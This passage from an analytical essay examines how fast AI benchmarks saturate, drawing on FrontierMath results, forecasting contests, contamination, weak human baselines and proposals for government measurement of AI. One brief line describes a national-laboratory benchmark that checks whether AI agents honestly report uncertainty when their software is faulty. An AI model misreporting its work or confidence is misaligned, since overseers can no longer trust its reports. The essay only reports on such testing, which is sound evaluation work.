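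| December 2024 | o3 (announced version) | OpenAI | Original | About 25% | – |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI | Original, 180 problems | 32% | – |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | Epoch AI | Original, 290 problems | 11% | – |
| Before the June 2026 audit | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI | Original | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch AI | Corrected | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Corrected | – | 98% |

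Clark's forecast had therefore come true by 12 June 2026, 19 months after he made it and more than 18 months before 2028 began. Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, the nearest equivalent to the benchmark he was writing about. It also passed 80% on Tier 4, which did not yet exist in November 2024. GPT-5.4 Pro's record on the original problems was still 30 points short of the target.

Fable 5 also met the condition that the AI should work alone. Epoch AI gives a model the problem, a Python tool and up to a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and the model must submit an answer without human help. Fable 5 came from Clark's own company, but Epoch AI ran the test, and OpenAI was the only developer with access to the commissioned solutions. Tao's estimate of "several years at least" was too long, even for the hardest problems in the set.

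### Problems that nobody has solved

Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, which makes automatic marking possible. Epoch AI's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), instead uses 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This also removes the weakness of marking only the final answer.

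AI systems had already settled several open problems by then. In July, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that he had found using Claude Fable 5. But people who announce such results rarely report how many other problems the system failed on, or what the attempts cost. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance and allowed $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models they tested solved none. Bloom had picked the problems partly for their difficulty, and a larger budget might well produce more solutions.

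## What fast saturation shows, and the case for better measurement

Clark drew three conclusions from the early saturation of one benchmark after another. When SuperGLUE replaced GLUE in April 2019, he took it as a sign that the field was moving fast. In January 2021, after models had passed SuperGLUE's human baseline, he wrote that AI needed better tests. In November 2024, introducing FrontierMath, he added that progress had shocked many of the people who built hard tests. Clark tends not to separate these three points in his entries, but they need different evidence.

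### What each conclusion needs

A benchmark's early saturation shows fast progress only if scores rose because models became more capable, the test began with plenty of headroom, and the test is fairly typical. A newsletter writer has more reason to return to a benchmark that models have mastered than to one they haven't, so Clark's back issues probably overstate the average speed of saturation. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the slower cases. On MathQA, a set of mathematical questions in ordinary language, people scored 87% and the best system 54.2%. On XTREME, which covers dozens of languages, people were still eight points ahead. Those gaps are more than three years old, but they existed long after models had saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE.

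We can say that experts underestimated progress only if we know what they expected beforehand. Test makers' hopes are poor evidence of this, because people who have just built a hard test want it to last. A dated, numerical forecast is much better evidence.

The case for better measurement requires the fewest assumptions, because a saturated test needs replacing whatever raised the scores. Contamination would weaken the claim about speed but make new tests more urgent.

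### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group released MATH, organized a forecasting contest in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a video recognition test, and a robustness test of how well image classifiers handle pictures altered to fool them.

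By June 2022, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, which a well-calibrated forecaster should miss only one time in ten. The best score on MATH was 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%. Timing exaggerated this miss, because Google published Minerva, the model that achieved the score, on the day of the deadline. The day before, the record was about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly optimistic. But the same forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast.

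The prizes were only about $20 per person for each yearly question, so some entrants may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. The group gave models only about a one-in-four chance of beating 50.3% by 2026.

Most of this concerns professional forecasters, while Clark was writing about AI's own experts. Steinhardt had thought the forecasts for MATH too aggressive, and his impression was that most researchers expected even less progress, but nobody had written those expectations down. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes what happened when experts did. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. The result on MATH, 69.6%, was a little below his median, and the result on MMLU was somewhat above it. In a separate 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave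 a median forecast of 80% on MATH for 2024. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, initially saw only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by then, and models passed that level a year early. Steinhardt thinks the experts improved partly because they were making formal predictions rather than talking informally, though those willing to enter may also have been better informed.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

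Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of that year. The table compares the two contests.

| Forecast for | Benchmark | Forecast | Actual | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
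| June 2022 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| June 2022 | Image robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| End of 2025 | Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| End of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |

The forecast was also nearly right on a fifth test in the 2025 survey, RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The one large miss was on Cybench. Based on the reasons a few dozen people gave, Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend, while others thought companies would hesitate to advertise hacking ability.

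The organizers recruited people for this survey mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a cross-section of the field. Their accuracy shows that someone who already expected very fast progress could predict benchmark scores quite well, but not that the typical researcher could. Even Clark, who also expected very fast progress, allowed until 2028 for a FrontierMath score that a model reached in June 2026. His claim that experts underestimated progress is well supported for 2021 and 2022, but it should not be treated as a permanent rule.

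### Reasons to distrust a rising score

Another objection to the claim about speed is contamination, along with the milder problem of overlap between a benchmark's training examples and its test questions. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a language model whose accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 76% to under 2% on items where it had seen neither the question nor the answer in training. This is a good reason to doubt any single public test, but contamination doesn't adequately explain the whole record, since Claude Fable 5 did well on FrontierMath even though Anthropic had no access to the solutions.

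A less obvious problem arises when test makers choose questions because current models fail them. Suppose two equally good models each answer 70% of a large pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test maker keeps only the questions that one model got wrong, that model will score 0% on the new test and the other will score about 70%. The gap looks like enormous progress even though the models are equally good. This effect probably explains some of the early gains on SuperGLUE, which looked for tasks that BERT did badly. MMLU took its questions from existing exams, so the effect doesn't explain its gains, but its scores rose at about the same rate.

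Weak human baselines are another problem, and the main subject of the paper by Tedeschi and colleagues. The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests (counting two diagnostic sets), but people and models were tested under very different conditions. On most tasks, people answered a random sample of 100 questions while models answered the full set. For BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions, the sample was 3% of the test. With only 100 questions, the human score of 89% has a standard error of about three points, and the best model led by 3.4. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, so some workers had little reason to take care. The answer keys also contained mistakes that no careful reader could anticipate. In one question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false.

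These faults seriously weaken the claim that models had overtaken people. Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that the faults don't prove the opposite, because nobody had run a fair comparison. The claim about speed is less affected, since a better human baseline would change the date when models passed it but not how quickly their scores had risen.

Companies can also tune their models for a particular test, as Clark has warned. In the same issue as his FrontierMath entry, he reviewed Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that beat Meta's best open model on several benchmarks. He thought the results looked legitimate, but noted that Chinese laboratories had sometimes been known to "juice their evals", producing models that looked promising on paper but were terrible in practice. He wrote that there was "really no substitute for talking to the model itself".

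Clark mentioned only Chinese laboratories, which compete with his own employer, but American companies have the same incentives. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people in the industry are employed to raise scores on it. Independent testing helps correct for favourable test conditions, which probably account for most of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3-mini, but it can't undo training aimed at the test.

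Some benchmark records depend more on tuning than others. According to Steinhardt, the record on MATH in June 2023 came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, including solutions to MATH's practice problems. The MMLU record came from ordinary GPT-4 with five examples in the prompt, so the gain on MMLU is better evidence of general progress.

### Flat scores and practical use

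In 2023, Stanford's AI Index, in which Clark was still involved, described saturation in terms of stalled scores. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, explains that the team compared each year's best results on about 50 benchmarks with those of the year before. Most had improved so little in 2022 that the team left some out of the report. The best score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022.

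Clark and Parli were describing different parts of the same curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens near the top. Taken alone, the flat part could also mean that research had slowed. But in the year that ImageNet scores barely rose, the record on MATH went from about 7% to at least 50%. This shows how a survey of nearly saturated tests can miss a large advance, although progress in mathematics doesn't prove that image recognition was still improving.

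Parli was more concerned that high scores did not make AI tools work as people wanted. She said ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks and still gave wrong answers. This seems to me the most serious objection, and making a test more secure will not answer it. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

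The 2025 survey offers some evidence on the other side. Its forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Customers were evidently finding uses for the models faster than even optimists had predicted. But revenue is only a rough guide to usefulness, and we can't use it to tell which benchmarks, if any, track usefulness.

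### Clark's proposals, 2018 to 2022

Clark was asking for better measurement before any of these language benchmarks were saturated. On 18 April 2018, five days before his GLUE entry, he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) complained that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, that robotics had no standard test environments, and that there was little data on where governments and companies were using AI.

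He hoped the AI Index would encourage people to fill these gaps, but thought the job was too large for it. He wanted the government to run more competitions, fund long-term measurement and perhaps make one agency the "pre-eminent measurer of AI". He proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for that role. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress before it closed in 1995. The lawmakers and the other witnesses agreed that the government needed ways to measure AI, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site.

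In January 2021, Clark called for harder tests and wanted them assembled into suites. He mentioned Dynabench as a candidate. On Dynabench, people look at a model's answers and write new questions that exploit its weaknesses. Developers can then train a better model, and the process repeats. Because the questions keep changing, Dynabench should not saturate as a fixed list does.

The method has drawbacks. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that the questions depend on which model the writers were trying to fool, and that writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses or on rare situations. Most Dynabench tasks also had no human baseline. And because the questions change, scores are hard to compare from one round to the next, which makes it harder to measure how fast AI is progressing.

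In July 2022, six days after Steinhardt's first deadline, Clark spoke to a National Academies committee on automation and the US workforce. The slides for a talk that day, *AI progress* (2022), reproduce Steinhardt's results and include the question of what the "combo of bad benchmarks and bad predictions" means for the future. They are unsigned but very probably Clark's, since the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists him as one of only three speakers.

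### What governments should measure

Clark makes his fullest proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), written with Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge. They argue that governments keep being surprised by AI because they rely on occasional meetings of experts. They distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement so that changes become visible.

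They want governments to keep testing AI products already in use. Their main example is facial recognition. In 2018, the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and in 2019 NIST found large disparities among more than a hundred systems. Each study covered a single point in time, but a government could continuously run the same prepared sets of images through commercial systems and publish a ranking, which would give companies a reason to improve. Officials would have only the access an ordinary customer has, which also suits developers such as Clark's own company.

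The other half of the proposal concerns research. Governments would count publications to see which fields were attracting attention, follow the best scores on established benchmarks, and track the computing power, data and money used to build new systems. They could learn more by combining tests. ImageNet, for instance, has a harder variant made of unmodified photographs that confuse AI systems, and another made of cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects. If scores rise on the original but not on the variants, the systems are becoming more accurate but not more reliable.

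Whittlestone and Clark suggest starting with small pilot projects tied to a specific policy need, because a measurement office could easily produce figures that nobody uses. They would let universities and companies do some of the work, but keep the goals and the core data under government control. Otherwise, they predict, the private sector will pay for measurement that serves its own interests. OpenAI came fairly close to this when it funded and owned most of FrontierMath.

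The paper's one conspicuous weakness is that it recommends SuperGLUE for tracking progress in language, although Clark had reported earlier the same year that models had solved it. A government that relied on SuperGLUE would have learned very little about the next generation of models. The paper asks governments to fund new tests where good ones are missing, but it says little about how a public body would manage to replace tests every year or two, as monitoring AI evidently requires.

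### Uptake by 2026

Governments have adopted part of this programme. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US created a similar body within NIST, the agency Clark had suggested. Both have tested models before release by agreement with the developers, which gives them closer access than Whittlestone and Clark proposed. Government laboratories also build benchmarks. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that checks whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) report their uncertainty honestly when their laboratory software is faulty.

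Continuous monitoring has taken longer to arrive. In November 2024, the committee Clark had addressed two years earlier was still calling for "near real-time" tracking of AI progress, as Blatt (2024) reported in *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*.

The tests in the newsletter have changed more. In early 2026, Clark wrote in *Import AI 447* that evaluation in the early 2020s had mostly meant testing a model once, before release. He now expected the field to study agents in the settings where they work, including how they interact with one another.

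The same issue covers AI GameStore, a set of 100 simple video games based on popular apps. About 100 people played each game for two minutes. The software paused the games every second to give the models time to think, and many models took 20 minutes or more. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored less than 10% of the human baseline. This figure is a geometric mean, so very low scores on some games reduce it sharply. A model that matched people on one game and got 1% of their score on another would get 10%, compared with about 50% using an ordinary average. Even allowing for this, the gap is large, though newer models have come out since. The design also offers a way to deal with saturation, because a person working with an AI model can make a new game in about half an hour.

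FrontierML, which Clark covered later in 2026, comes closer to paid work. An agent gets a budget of $10, $50 or $200 and 12 hours to build a machine-learning system for each of 21 tasks. It can rent computing power, buy data and train models, and the examiners test the result on hidden data. With $10 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 improved the average score by 45.4 points, compared with 56 for a human researcher. With $200, it gained 58.8 points and the human gained 66.1. That leaves a gap of only about seven points, and the human baseline appears to rest on a single person.
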